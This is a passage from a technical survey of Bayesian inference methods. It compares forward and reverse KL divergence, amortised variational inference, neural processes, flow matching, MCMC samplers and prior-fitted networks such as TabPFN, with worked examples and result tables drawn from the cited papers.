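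Simulation makes forward KL practical. Forward KL averages over the true posterior, which is unknown for any given dataset, but the parameters that produced a simulated dataset are a random draw from that dataset's posterior. Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) note in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* that this works only if the datasets come from the assumed model. Reverse KL needs density formulas but allows training on datasets from any source, including real ones.

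| Method | KL direction | Target | Optimisation | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variational inference | Reverse | Parameters | For each dataset | Prior and likelihood densities |
| Amortised variational inference | Reverse | Parameters | Once | The same densities, and many datasets |
| Neural posterior estimation | Forward | Parameters | Once | Simulated datasets with their parameters |
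| Direct prediction | Forward | Forecast | Once | Many datasets |

Other combinations include expectation propagation, which uses forward KL on the parameters, one dataset at a time. *Amortized Variational Inference for Joint Posterior and Predictive Distributions* (Feng and Huan, 2026) trains a single system with reverse KL on both the parameters and the forecast.

The reverse KL for a forecast contains the logarithm of an integral over the posterior, so Feng and Huan minimise an upper bound instead. For a normal likelihood with known noise, the forecast that minimises this bound leaves out the uncertainty about the parameters. In the insect example, it is N(13.77, 2²) instead of N(13.77, 2.27²). The method also penalises errors in the forecast's mean and variance, which counteracts this omission. In the paper's experiments, the method gave more accurate forecasts than fitting a posterior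 and then predicting from it.

### A posterior with two peaks

Suppose the posterior for t is an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), and r must be normal. As with the two-peaked forecast, the best choice under forward KL is N(0, 10). Its reverse KL is 0.94 nats, and even the best normal distribution centred on zero has a reverse KL of 0.84. N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1) each have a reverse KL of only 0.69, so the best choice under reverse KL covers a single peak. The optimiser's starting point usually determines which peak that is.

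Reverse KL is the average of log(r/posterior) over values drawn from r. Nearly all values from N(3, 1) lie under the right-hand peak, where r is twice as dense as the posterior because half of the posterior's probability is elsewhere. The reverse KL is therefore about log 2, or 0.69 nats, and moving the peaks further apart would not raise it above this figure. An approximation can thus miss half of the posterior and still have an ELBO within 0.7 nats of its maximum.

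The effect on forecasts depends on how the parameter affects the next observation. If the next observation is t plus noise with a variance of 1, the exact forecast is an equal mixture of N(−3, 2) and N(3, 2), whereas the variational forecast is N(3, 2). The variational forecast's expected log loss is 3.9 nats higher than that of the exact forecast. A network trained to output a normal forecast would at best produce N(0, 11), with an expected log loss 0.2 nats higher than that of the exact forecast.

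But if the observation depends only on the size of t, not its sign, both peaks imply the same forecast. N(3, 1) then predicts perfectly, while N(0, 10) gives too much weight to values near zero. Many models have equivalent peaks. For example, swapping the labels of two clusters, or swapping two hidden units of a neural network, changes the parameters but not the predictions.

### Two correlated weights

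A normal posterior can also cause problems for variational inference. Suppose a regression model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise with variance 1, and the posterior for the two weights is normal with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The weights can be correlated like this when the inputs tend to move in opposite directions in the data.

Mean-field variational inference treats the weights as independent. Consider a Gaussian posterior over two weights, each with variance 1, whose correlation is 0.9. If the approximation gives each weight variance v, the reverse KL is v/0.19 − log v plus a constant. This is smallest at v = 0.19, which is the variance one weight would have if the other were known (1 − 0.9²). Minimising the forward KL instead gives each weight the correct variance of 1, but the approximation still ignores the correlation.

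| | Exact | Independent factors, reverse KL | Independent factors, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each weight | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Variance of w₁ + w₂ | 3.8 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Variance of w₁ − w₂ | 0.2 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Extra log loss at inputs (1, 1) | 0 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Extra log loss at inputs (1, −1) | 0 | 0.005 | 0.16 |

The reverse-KL approximation understates the variance of w₁ + w₂ by a factor of ten because it must be narrow enough to fit the posterior's narrow direction, w₁ − w₂. Its forecast is therefore far too confident at input (1, 1), though nearly right at (1, −1). Using the forward KL divergence instead moves most of the error to (1, −1).

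Direct prediction avoids this error. The exact forecast is N(0, 4.8) at the first input and N(0, 1.2) at the second, and a network with a normal output can express both. It outputs one mean and one variance per query, however many weights the model has. Variational inference could also avoid the error by using a full covariance matrix, but for a model with 1,000 weights that matrix includes 499,500 correlations.

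A network that outputs only forecasts doesn't estimate a regression model's coefficients. Mittal and colleagues point out that such a network can't be used to judge a feature's relevance from its coefficient, which is often the purpose of a regression.

### Amortised variational inference

Amortised variational inference trains one *inference function* f, usually a neural network, that takes a dataset and returns the settings of r. Ordinary and amortised variational inference maximise, respectively,

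E[ max over r of ELBO(r; D) ]

max over f of E[ ELBO(f(D); D) ]

In *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2019) describe the change as moving the maximisation outside the average. One shared function cannot do better than optima found separately for each dataset, and its shortfall is called the *amortisation gap*. Shu and colleagues write the total reverse KL as the sum of this gap and the *approximation gap*, which remains even when r is the best member of its family for every dataset.

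The amortisation gap is how much worse r is than the best approximation in its family. A prediction network's amortisation error is measured against the exact forecast instead, so it includes any error that arises because the form of the network's output can't represent that forecast.

Suppose an inference function for the insects receives the average length of the specimens but not their number, which is one or three with equal probability. It returns a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of that average and whose variance is fixed. The ideal slope is 0.69 for one specimen and 0.87 for three. The best single slope is 0.81, with a variance of 1.64, which leaves an amortisation gap of 0.07 nats. The approximation gap is zero because the exact posterior is normal. A function that also receives the number of specimens can close the amortisation gap.

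#### When the gap can close

In *Amortized Variational Inference*, Margossian and Blei (2023) study models in which each observation x_n has its own hidden variable z_n. They compare mean-field inference, which fits a separate factor for each z_n, with a shared neural network that takes x_n and returns the factor. The network can match the separately fitted factors only if some function maps every observation to its optimal factor and the network is flexible enough to represent that function.

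They prove that the first condition holds for *simple hierarchical models*, in which each z_n depends only on the shared parameters θ, and each x_n only on θ and its own z_n:

p(θ, z, x) = p(θ) Π p(z_n | θ) p(x_n | z_n, θ)

In simple hierarchical models, equal observations have equal optimal variational factors, so a function of x_n can give the optimal factor for each observation. Conversely, if such a function exists for every model with a given pattern of dependence, that pattern must be that of a simple hierarchical model.

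In their linear example, θ has a flat prior, z_n follows N(0, 1) and x_n follows N(θ + τz_n, σ²). The optimal factor for z_n has the mean

τ(x_n − x̄) / (σ² + τ²)

and the same variance for every n. The function therefore needs a slope, an intercept and a variance, which is three numbers for any quantity of data.

The intercept depends on x̄, the average of the whole dataset, so this function works only for the dataset it was fitted to. It shares the computation for inference across observations within one dataset, whereas a prediction network shares it across datasets and must therefore take the entire context as input.

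If z_n also depends on the previous observation, a function that receives x_{n−1} as well as x_n can close the gap. For hidden Markov models, in which each hidden state depends on the one before, Margossian and Blei show that the gap remains even with additional inputs. They compare against the best mean-field approximation, so the result doesn't limit how well a network can forecast such a sequence. Closing the gap also doesn't correct mean-field errors, such as the variance of 0.38 for the two weights.

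#### When a less flexible function helps

A larger amortisation gap on the training data isn't always harmful. Shu and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on small image datasets and smoothed the inference function by adding noise to its input. On new handwritten digits, the total reverse KL fell from 8.5 to 6.3 nats, and the negative log likelihood fell from 86.9 to 86.5. They attribute the improvement to less overfitting. This remedy is less useful for a network trained on a continuous supply of new simulated datasets.

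### Neural processes trained with two objectives

A *neural process* combines amortised inference with prediction. An encoder maps the context D to a distribution r(z | D) over a hidden vector z that represents the task. A decoder turns z and an input into a forecast. Because all the forecasts share one draw of z, they can be correlated.

Researchers usually train neural processes with an objective derived from the ELBO. If Y stands for the held-out outcomes, it is

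E[ log p(Y | z) ] − KL( r(z | D, Y) || r(z | D) )

where z comes from r(z | D, Y). A true ELBO would have p(z | D) in place of r(z | D), but nobody can compute it. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning Stationary Stochastic Process Prediction with Convolutional Neural Processes*, show that the objective equals

log p(Y | D) − KL( r(z | D, Y) || r*(z) )

Here p(Y | D) is the network's own forecast, and r* is r(z | D) updated with Y by Bayes' theorem. The first term is the ordinary predictive score. The second penalises an encoder whose distributions for D alone and for D with Y are inconsistent. The penalty would be zero for a perfect network, but a limited one may give up some accuracy to reduce the penalty.

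Foong and colleagues therefore propose maximising only the predictive term. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related point that, with unlimited datasets, training on this term minimises an expected KL divergence that the amortised variational objective omits. Foong and colleagues estimate the term, which has an average over z inside a logarithm, using 16 to 32 draws of z. This estimate is too low on average, and training with a single draw would remove the randomness from z.

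The experiment used an existing architecture, the attentive neural process, trained with both objectives. The scores below are lower bounds on the log likelihood, so higher is better.

| Functions | Predictive objective | ELBO-type objective |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, Matérn kernel | −0.73 | −0.96 |
| Gaussian process, weakly periodic | −1.14 | −1.37 |
| Sawtooth | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The ELBO-type objective did better than the predictive objective on sawtooth functions, but worse when the test inputs lay outside the training range. On images of faces, their scores of 6.04 and 5.98 were within the margin of error. For the convolutional neural process that the paper introduces, the predictive objective did much better, scoring 2.11 against 0.99 on handwritten digits.

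These bounds can be loose, so small differences between them mean little. The objective's effect is clearer in the samples. With the ELBO-type objective, the attentive network tended to sample nearly identical functions and model all the uncertainty as noise. The predictive objective reduced this problem.

#### The same comparison in classification

Gordon, Bronskill and colleagues (2018) made a similar comparison for image classification in *Meta-Learning Probabilistic Inference For Prediction*. Their network reads a few labelled images per class and returns an independent normal distribution for each weight of a classifier. They trained the network once to minimise log loss on held-out images and once by amortised variational inference. They also ran variational inference separately on each task. The table gives the log loss on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters.

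| Classes | Images per class | Amortised variational | Separate variational | Predictive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.179 | 0.144 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.137 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.456 | 0.393 | 0.079 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.253 | 0.078 | 0.031 |

With five images per class, separate optimisation removed most of amortised variational inference's disadvantage. With one image per class, it removed much less, so most of the disadvantage in that case comes from the objective. Gordon and colleagues attribute this to variational inference's tendency to underfit small datasets.

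Accuracy does not capture all of the difference between the two methods. With 20 classes and five images per class, separate variational inference and predictive training were both 98.8% accurate, but separate variational inference had more than twice the log loss.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the direction of the KL divergence, because predictive training also changed the target from weights to labels and scored held-out images, whereas the variational objective scored images the network had already received.

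Training on predictions can still produce an accurate posterior. Gordon and colleagues trained a small inference network with only the predictive loss on 250 tasks with normally distributed data, as in the insect problem. The network's distributions for the unknown means closely matched the exact posteriors. Such a match is possible when different parameters imply different forecasts. If the posterior has several peaks that imply the same forecasts, the predictive loss is the same whether the approximation includes all of them or just one.

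### Forward and reverse KL on parameters

Mittal and colleagues kept the target fixed and compared the two directions of KL divergence. They trained networks to output posteriors over the parameters of several standard models, using either forward KL (neural posterior estimation) or reverse KL (amortised variational inference). They represented each posterior as either a normal distribution with independent components or a normalising flow, which can have several peaks. These are the results for transformers, with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC, for reference.

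| Problem and score | Forward, normal | Reverse, normal | Forward, flow | Reverse, flow | MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means of two clusters, squared error | 2.50 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Linear regression, 100 inputs, squared error | 45.9 | 28.7 | 43.3 | 29.4 | 18.7 |
| Neural-network regression, 1 input, squared error | 49.7 | 0.42 | 16.1 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Linear classification, 100 inputs, accuracy | 63.0% | 68.2% | 64.3% | 68.7% | 62.1% |

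Reverse KL gave better predictions in every row. The largest differences arise because some posteriors have equivalent peaks. With two clusters, a normal distribution fitted with forward KL spreads over both ways of labelling the clusters and often places a cluster mean in the empty space between them. Reverse KL fits one labelling, which predicts just as well as both. A flow can represent two peaks, and using one removed most of forward KL's disadvantage on this problem.

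The scoring method also favours narrow posteriors. Mittal and colleagues draw one set of parameters at a time, predict with it and average the errors, instead of averaging the forecasts first. For the two correlated weights at inputs (1, 1), the expected squared error is 8.6 for draws from the exact posterior and 5.2 for draws from the overconfident reverse-KL approximation, even though the approximation's log loss is 0.62 nats worse. This scoring method probably explains why maximum likelihood, which ignores uncertainty, beat MCMC in linear classification with 70.3%. It may also explain part of reverse KL's lead, but not the gap between 49.7 and 0.42, since MCMC scored 0.37.

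Mittal and colleagues also compared the posteriors themselves with MCMC samples, using the squared Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one set of samples must move to match another. The ranking depended on the problem. For the two clusters, the forward-KL flow was closer, with a distance of 1.20 against 3.00 for the reverse-KL flow. In linear regression with 100 inputs, reverse KL was closer, with 4.90 against 5.64. In neural-network regression, both distances were about as large as the prior's, so by this measure neither network had recovered the posterior, even though reverse KL's predictions were excellent.

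Reverse KL can also train on any data, which helped in a test where the data came from a Gaussian process but the networks assumed a neural-network regression model. With normal outputs, the squared error was 14.7 for forward KL and 0.16 for reverse KL. Training the reverse-KL network on Gaussian-process data reduced its error to 0.07. A direct prediction network could also use such data, since its loss requires only observations.

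The results on real tables were mostly in the same direction. Using a linear model, a recurrent network with a flow output classified 76.5% of cases correctly after forward-KL training and 66.3% after reverse-KL training.

#### When both methods use a full covariance matrix

*Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) compares forward and reverse KL for normal approximations that include correlations. Its network takes a description of the model and the data as input, and is trained on simulated pairs by minimizing forward KL. The baseline is variational inference with a full covariance matrix, run separately on each dataset. On problems of the same sizes as those in training, the network's errors were of the same order as those of the longer variational runs.

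On datasets larger than those the network was trained on, variational inference was about ten times more accurate, with a Wasserstein-type distance from the reference of 0.0025, compared with 0.027 for the network. With more parameters than in training, the network was slightly more accurate, at 0.031 compared with 0.042 for variational inference. Variational inference has an advantage on unfamiliar sizes because it is optimised separately for each dataset and doesn't rely on past training.

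Ko and Domke can also correct the network's posterior by *importance sampling*. They draw parameters from r and weight each draw by the prior times the likelihood, divided by r. This reduced the distance on the larger datasets from 0.027 to 0.0013, below that of variational inference. The correction requires density formulas, and it works only if r covers the whole posterior. In the two-peak example, only about one draw in 700 from N(3, 1) is below zero, so almost no draws would fall near the left-hand peak. N(0, 10) covers both peaks. In the experiments, the forward-KL network gave better draws than variational inference when data were scarce or came from mixed types of likelihood, and similar ones when data were plentiful.

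### Learning full posteriors by flow matching

*Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) approximates the posterior with *flow matching*, which trains a transformer to move random points until they follow the posterior. This method does not restrict the approximation to a normal distribution or minimise a KL divergence.

At each training step, a program draws parameters t and a dataset D, a starting point t₀ from a standard normal distribution, and a time s between 0 and 1. The network receives D, s and the point (1 − s)t₀ + st, which is on the line from t₀ to t. It predicts the line's direction, t − t₀, and the loss is the squared error (the full formulas include a constant very close to 1). Many simulated lines pass near the same point, so the network learns their average direction for each dataset. To sample from a posterior, the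 user starts at a point drawn from the standard normal distribution and follows the predicted directions from s = 0 to s = 1.

Like neural posterior estimation, the method needs only simulated pairs of parameters and data. Reuter and colleagues trained a separate network for each version of three kinds of model: generalised linear models, factor analysis and Gaussian mixtures. They compared the networks with four forms of variational inference, ranging from independent normal distributions to a normalising flow, on 50 synthetic and 17 real datasets. They judged both approaches against the exact posterior where it was available and against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo otherwise.

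One score measures how well a classifier can distinguish a method's samples from the reference, where 0.5 means it can't. The other is a Wasserstein distance. The table gives the best variational result in each case.

| Model and data | Classifier score, network | Classifier score, variational | Distance, network | Distance, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models, synthetic | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.58 |
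| Linear models, real | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Factor analysis, synthetic | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 1.96 |
| Factor analysis, real | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Mixtures, synthetic | 0.83 | 0.99 | 4.35 | 7.49 |
| Mixtures, real | 0.88 | 0.96 | 10.69 | 11.52 |

The network's advantage was largest on synthetic data, which came from the same process as its training data. On real data, variational inference had the smaller distance for linear models and factor analysis. Reuter and colleagues suspect numerical problems in computing the distance for factor analysis, because the network had the better classifier score there.

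For mixtures, the network reproduced posteriors with two peaks, which variational inference mostly reduced to one. Even the variational flow, which can in principle represent two peaks, failed on a mixture dataset of 50 points, so flexibility alone was not enough. Flexibility also mattered for the network, whose posteriors were clearly worse when a single normal distribution replaced flow matching.

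The network was no better than the variational methods for linear models with 20 or 50 parameters, where the measures are less sensitive. Better posterior samples also did not lead to better point predictions. Variational inference predicted well on the linear models, especially those with many parameters, and the network was generally competitive.

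## Comparison with Markov chain Monte Carlo

Variational inference and trained networks both keep whatever error remains when optimisation stops. MCMC uses sampling instead of optimisation. It draws parameter values from a chain whose long-run distribution is the posterior, so the user can reduce the error on the dataset at hand by running the chain for longer.

### How a chain finds the posterior

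The Metropolis algorithm is the simplest form of MCMC. It needs a function f(t) proportional to the posterior density, such as the prior times the likelihood. At each step, the algorithm proposes a new value t′ by adding a random amount to the current value t, with moves in either direction equally likely. It then computes the ratio f(t′)/f(t). If the ratio is at least 1, it moves to t′. Otherwise it moves with probability equal to the ratio, and if it stays, it records t again.

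Suppose the chain for the insects of 16, 12 and 15 cm is at a species mean of 14 cm and the program proposes 15 cm. The posterior density at 15 is 0.54 times the density at 14, so the chain moves with probability 0.54. It would always accept a proposed move from 15 to 14. The integral in Bayes' theorem divides both densities, so it cancels from their ratio.

The two-coin example shows why this works. After one head, the posterior probability of the 0.8 coin is 0.8. If the program always proposes the other coin, the chain leaves the 0.8 coin with probability 0.25 and the 0.2 coin with probability 1. Once the chain has an 80% chance of being on the 0.8 coin, it is equally likely to move in either direction (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 × 1), so that chance stays at 80%.

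With many parameters, random proposals work badly, because small steps explore slowly and the chain rejects most large ones. Better samplers use the gradient of the log posterior. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* gives a simple version, the Langevin update:

new t = t + η ∇log p(t | D) + √(2η) ξ

Here η is the step size and ξ is standard normal noise. The gradient pulls the chain towards higher density, and the noise keeps it from settling at a peak. Without an acceptance test, the draws follow the posterior exactly only in the limit as η approaches zero.

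Hamiltonian methods give the current value a random velocity, then use the gradient to simulate its path as a ball rolling over a landscape of height −log f. An acceptance test at the end of the path corrects the numerical error, and the chain can accept distant proposals most of the time. The no-U-turn sampler (NUTS) sets the path length automatically by stopping when the path starts to double back.

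*Going NUTS with ADVI* (2026) compares MCMC samplers and variational inference on Prophet, a model for forecasting time series. A Metropolis sampler had not converged after a million draws and two hours, whereas NUTS converged after 550 draws and 87 seconds. Two versions of variational inference converged in 15 and 19 seconds.

### Error that shrinks with computation

After one head, each posterior draw gives a probability of heads of either 0.8 or 0.2, and the exact forecast is the posterior mean, 0.68. The standard deviation of a single draw is 0.24, so the average of 100 independent draws has a standard error of 0.024. Reducing that error tenfold, to 0.0024, takes 10,000 draws and so a hundred times the computation.

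If a trained network outputs 0.70 and is wrong by 0.02, running it again does not reduce the error. In this example, MCMC has a standard error of 0.02 after 144 independent draws, so it is typically less accurate than the network with fewer draws than that and more accurate with more.

Draws from a chain are not independent, however. Suppose the program proposes switching coins on only one step in ten. The chain then stays on the same coin for long stretches, and successive draws have a correlation of 0.875. Ten thousand such draws give an estimate only as precise as one from 667 independent draws, a number called the *effective sample size*, and the standard error rises from 0.0024 to 0.0093.

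The early draws also depend on where the chain starts. If this chain starts on the 0.2 coin, its probability of being on the 0.8 coin is 0.59 after ten steps and 0.799 after 50. Users therefore discard the draws from an early phase called *burn-in* or warm-up.

### Missed peaks and convergence checks

A chain can also entirely miss part of the posterior. For example, a posterior might have two equal normal peaks at −6 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. The density halfway between them is about 33 million times lower than at either peak, so a chain that moves in small steps will almost never cross from one to the other.

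The usual safeguard is to run several chains from different starting points and compute *R-hat*, which compares the spread of the pooled draws to the spread within each chain. A value near 1 suggests that the chains agree, and *Going NUTS with ADVI* requires R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400. If one chain is stuck at each peak, R-hat is about 8.5. But if every chain starts near the same peak, R-hat is close to 1 and does not reveal any missed peaks.

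In *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a NUTS run on a neural network produced no numerical warnings, but the paper cautions that this single chain describes only one local peak of the posterior. That was enough for the paper's purposes.

Reordering the 16 hidden units in one layer of a neural network gives 2 × 10¹³ equivalent peaks in the posterior. Missing these copies does not affect a forecast, but other peaks may give different predictions. Hülskamp and colleagues note that MCMC is not guaranteed to converge in finite time and that nobody can explore such a posterior completely. A user can reduce the sampling error by running the chain longer, but cannot be sure that it has found every peak.

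### What each method requires

A prediction network needs only simulated datasets, whereas MCMC needs a formula for the prior times the likelihood and, for gradient-based samplers, its derivatives.

The priors used to train tabular models show how much this difference can matter. These priors are programs that build a random graph, pass noise through it and read the columns of a table from some of its nodes. Hülskamp and colleagues list several obstacles to MCMC besides the hidden variables and discontinuities. TabPFN's program sets the boundaries between classes using the outcomes in the dataset itself, so the rows are not independent even when the task is known. TabICLv2's program discards datasets that fail a test of predictability, so a correct likelihood would have to account for the discarded ones. The graph has between 2 and 32 nodes, so the number of parameters differs from task to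 task. Ten nodes already allow 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs without cycles.

A simulator handles all of this in ordinary code. Müller and colleagues (2025) give the related example of a prior over neural-network architectures. A program can draw an architecture and then its weights, whereas an MCMC chain needs special moves between parameter spaces of different dimensions.

Some problems suit only MCMC. For example, a flat prior over all real numbers has a simple formula and often leads to a valid posterior, but no program can draw training tasks from it.

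### The speed comparisons of 2022

The best-known evidence that networks can replace MCMC comes from the 2022 conference paper in which Müller and colleagues introduced PFNs. They first tested the network on Gaussian processes with fixed hyperparameters, for which the exact prediction can be computed. On problems with one input, the network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. With five inputs and up to 2,000 observations, its log loss was very close to the optimum and got closer with more training datasets.

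The next experiment put a prior on the smoothness, scale and noise of the Gaussian process, so its predictions no longer had an exact formula. The network was compared with two other methods. One found the single most probable settings for each dataset and ignored the uncertainty about them. The other used NUTS to draw settings from the posterior. The network had a lower log loss than either method.

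The last comparison used two Bayesian neural networks. One had 3 inputs and hidden layers of 5 units, and the other had 8 inputs and hidden layers of 64 units. Each of the 100 test datasets had 100 observations as context and 200 to predict.

| Problem | Competitor | How much faster the network was |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, unknown settings | Single best settings | Over 200 times |
| Gaussian process, unknown settings | NUTS | 1,000 to 8,000 times |
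| Bayesian neural network | Variational inference | 1,000 times, at equal loss |
| Bayesian neural network | NUTS | 10,000 times, at equal loss |

These ratios compare the time per dataset after training, so they exclude the training itself, which took up to a few days on one GPU, and the search for a good learning rate. The networks ran on a GPU, while NUTS ran on a CPU, where it was faster than on a GPU. For the Bayesian neural networks, NUTS used a single chain, so it made no use of parallel hardware and there were no other chains to compare it with.

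The MCMC runs are also a poor standard for judging the network's accuracy, because NUTS had a higher log loss than the network on the Gaussian processes. Hülskamp and colleagues add that the released code covers only some of the experiments and, as far as they can tell, contains inconsistencies that limit what some experiments show.

Samplers have improved since. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) starts its chains from separately trained neural networks, then runs a sampler that uses a fixed number of gradient evaluations. It reports better predictions and shorter running times than a NUTS-based alternative. In the 2026 test by Hülskamp and colleagues, MCMC with 24 such chains slightly outperformed the network.

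That reverses the ranking on accuracy, but the 24 chains took 1.44 million steps per task, compared with one forward pass for the network. The network is still far faster, but the 2022 speed ratios are for particular samplers on particular hardware and shouldn't be applied to current ones.

### When training pays for itself

Training a network saves computation only if people use it on enough datasets. The break-even number is

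training cost / (MCMC cost per dataset − network cost per dataset)

TabPFN's second version took 2,700 GPU-hours to train, according to Müller and colleagues (2025). If using it saved ten GPU-minutes per dataset, the total saving would equal the training time after 16,200 datasets. It would take 162,000 datasets at one minute each, or 2,700 at an hour each. These savings are assumed for illustration, since MCMC can't run on TabPFN's prior.

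A publicly released network is trained once for many users, so someone who downloads it saves time over MCMC from the first dataset. A research group that trains a network for its own model saves time only after analyzing enough of its own datasets to make up for the training time.

The calculation also assumes that the prior stays the same. A statistician using MCMC can change the prior and rerun the chain, but most networks must be retrained. Ko and Domke's network reduces the need for retraining by taking the model as an input. Its training covered three families of priors, up to 16 parameters and up to 256 observations. With importance weighting, it matched much longer NUTS runs using a fraction of the computation per dataset. Adding a new type of likelihood requires training only a small additional component.

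### The case for replacing MCMC

In their 2025 position paper, Müller and colleagues predict that PFNs will dominate most applications of Bayesian prediction. They limit this claim to forecasts and accept that MCMC and variational inference still dominate Bayesian inference in general. Two of the five authors list an affiliation with Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN.

The argument is partly practical, since MCMC can be hard to implement correctly, while a forward pass through a neural network is a standard operation. The paper also predicts that computing power for training neural networks will grow faster than computing power for specialised inference, because industry invests so heavily in training. A simulator can use extra computing power to generate more training data, even though the supply of real data hardly grows in many fields.

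The paper answers the objection that MCMC is correct in the limit of unlimited computation by referring back to the practical advantages, but it offers no equivalent guarantee. The objection is strongest when one important decision depends on one dataset, because an analyst can run many chains for days, whereas rerunning a fixed network would give the same result. It matters less when there are thousands of datasets and only seconds for each, because no chain will come close to converging in that time.

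Critics also note that the computation attention requires grows with the square of the number of observations. Müller and colleagues respond that other Bayesian methods usually scale even worse and that more efficient architectures exist. TabPFN-3, which handles a million rows, has since weakened this objection.

The lack of parameter estimates is a stronger objection. The paper suggests training networks to report parameters as well, which is possible for some models with flow matching. It also argues, correctly, that writing a simulator makes the assumptions behind a forecast explicit, but this doesn't show which parameter values the data support.

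The paper describes another disadvantage of PFNs in applications that need very fast predictions. A PFN combines fitting and prediction, so unless it stores its intermediate results, it has to process the context again for every new batch of queries. After an MCMC run, the stored draws can be reused for any number of queries.

### Combining networks with MCMC

An analyst can use different methods for different datasets. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) uses a trained network for datasets where its output passes certain checks, and slower methods for the rest. The network outputs a posterior over parameters rather than a forecast, and the later stages need a formula for the likelihood. The workflow therefore can't correct the output of a network like TabPFN under the prior it was trained on.

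For each dataset, the program first draws 2,000 parameter values from the network's posterior. It accepts these draws unless the dataset's summary is further from the average summary of the simulated training datasets than 95% of the training summaries are.

If a dataset fails this test, the program corrects the draws by importance sampling. It weights each draw by the prior times the likelihood, divided by the network's density, as Ko and Domke do. Suppose that after one head, a network wrongly assigns each coin a probability of 0.5. Draws of the 0.8 coin get the weight 0.5 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.8, and draws of the 0.2 coin get 0.2. The weighted draws give the 0.8 coin its correct probability of 0.8.

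Weighting becomes unreliable when a few draws carry most of the weight. Li and colleagues therefore smooth the largest weights by fitting a Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to them. Its shape parameter, k̂, measures how extreme these weights are, and the program accepts the weighted draws if k̂ is at most 0.7. This check can miss a peak from which the network produced no draws, because only values the network produced have weights.

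MCMC handles the remaining datasets, running 2,048 chains in parallel on a GPU and starting them from the network's draws. With so many chains, each needs to contribute only one draw after warm-up. The result is accepted or rejected based on a version of R-hat designed for many short chains.

Li and colleagues tested the workflow on four models. To make the test harder, they drew the extreme-value data from a prior twice as wide as the training prior. The perception data came from experiments with mice, and the decision-time data came from an online psychological test. The break-even numbers below are calculated from the paper's running times and include the time taken by the later stages.

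| Model | Datasets | Network accepted | Accepted after weighting | Sent to MCMC | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 52% | 36% | 12% | 41 datasets |
| Binary regression | 10,000 | 95% | 4% | 0.6% | 12 |
| Perception | 8,526 | 85% | 14% | 1% | 23 |
| Decision times | 15,000 | 90% | 6% | 4.5% | 116 |

These numbers are far below the 16,200 of the TabPFN example because the models have at most ten parameters and the networks trained in 1 to 85 minutes. Running MCMC on every dataset would have taken about ten days of GPU time by the paper's estimate, whereas the workflow took half a day. In the decision model, about 80% of the workflow's time went to the 4.5% of datasets that needed MCMC. Only 183 datasets across the four models failed the final check.

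Li and colleagues compared samples of their results with carefully tuned NUTS runs. Weighted draws were nearly as accurate as those from MCMC. Draws accepted directly from the network were less accurate, though still good for most datasets. They were poor for some, because a dataset can resemble the training data and still have a posterior that the network approximates badly. Li and colleagues recommend weighting the draws for every dataset when accuracy is critical.

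Rejected draws can still be useful as starting points for MCMC chains. On 20 datasets per model that had failed both earlier checks, chains started from the network's draws needed less warm-up than chains started at random for the extreme-value and decision-time models. The choice of starting point made little difference for the binary regression model, and random starts were better at first for the perception model.

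*BayesFlow 2* (2026) describes a Python package for training networks to estimate posteriors or likelihoods, including those of multilevel models.

### Checking calibration with simulated data

Before using a network on real data, Li and colleagues test it by *simulation-based calibration*. A program draws a parameter from the prior and simulates a dataset from it. The method under test then returns, say, nine posterior draws, and the program counts how many are smaller than the true parameter. If the posterior is correct, the true value and the nine draws come from the same distribution, so each count from 0 to 9 should occur in 10% of simulations.

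Suppose a network for the insect problem gives the right posterior mean but half the right standard deviation. The true value then falls outside the range of the nine draws too often, and the counts 0 and 9 each occur 24% of the time.

A method that ignores the data and always returns the prior, N(10, 3²), passes this test perfectly. Li and colleagues therefore also compare the estimates with the true parameters. Ranking the log likelihoods of the parameter values, instead of the values themselves, also detects the failure, because the true parameter usually fits the data generated from it better than a random draw from the prior does.

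Calibration checks are much faster with a network than with MCMC. A network processes a thousand simulated datasets in a few seconds, while MCMC would take about 13 hours for the decision model, at 46 seconds per dataset. A similar check works for networks that output forecasts. It records where each held-out outcome falls in the predicted distribution. For a continuous outcome, these positions should be spread evenly if the forecasts are calibrated.

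A good result in simulation-based calibration means that the posteriors are calibrated on average over the prior, but it is little evidence that they are calibrated for any one dataset. A newer version, posterior simulation-based calibration, tests the method for the dataset at hand by simulating new data from parameter values that are plausible given the real observations. This requires new simulations for every dataset and a network that accepts twice as many observations.

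## What prior and posterior a trained network implies

A prediction network outputs only forecasts. If these match the forecasts of a Bayesian forecaster with a particular prior, the network implies that prior and a posterior for every context, even if its activations represent neither. The implied prior can differ from the training prior. Researchers can test whether a network has an implied prior and can draw samples from it.

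### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

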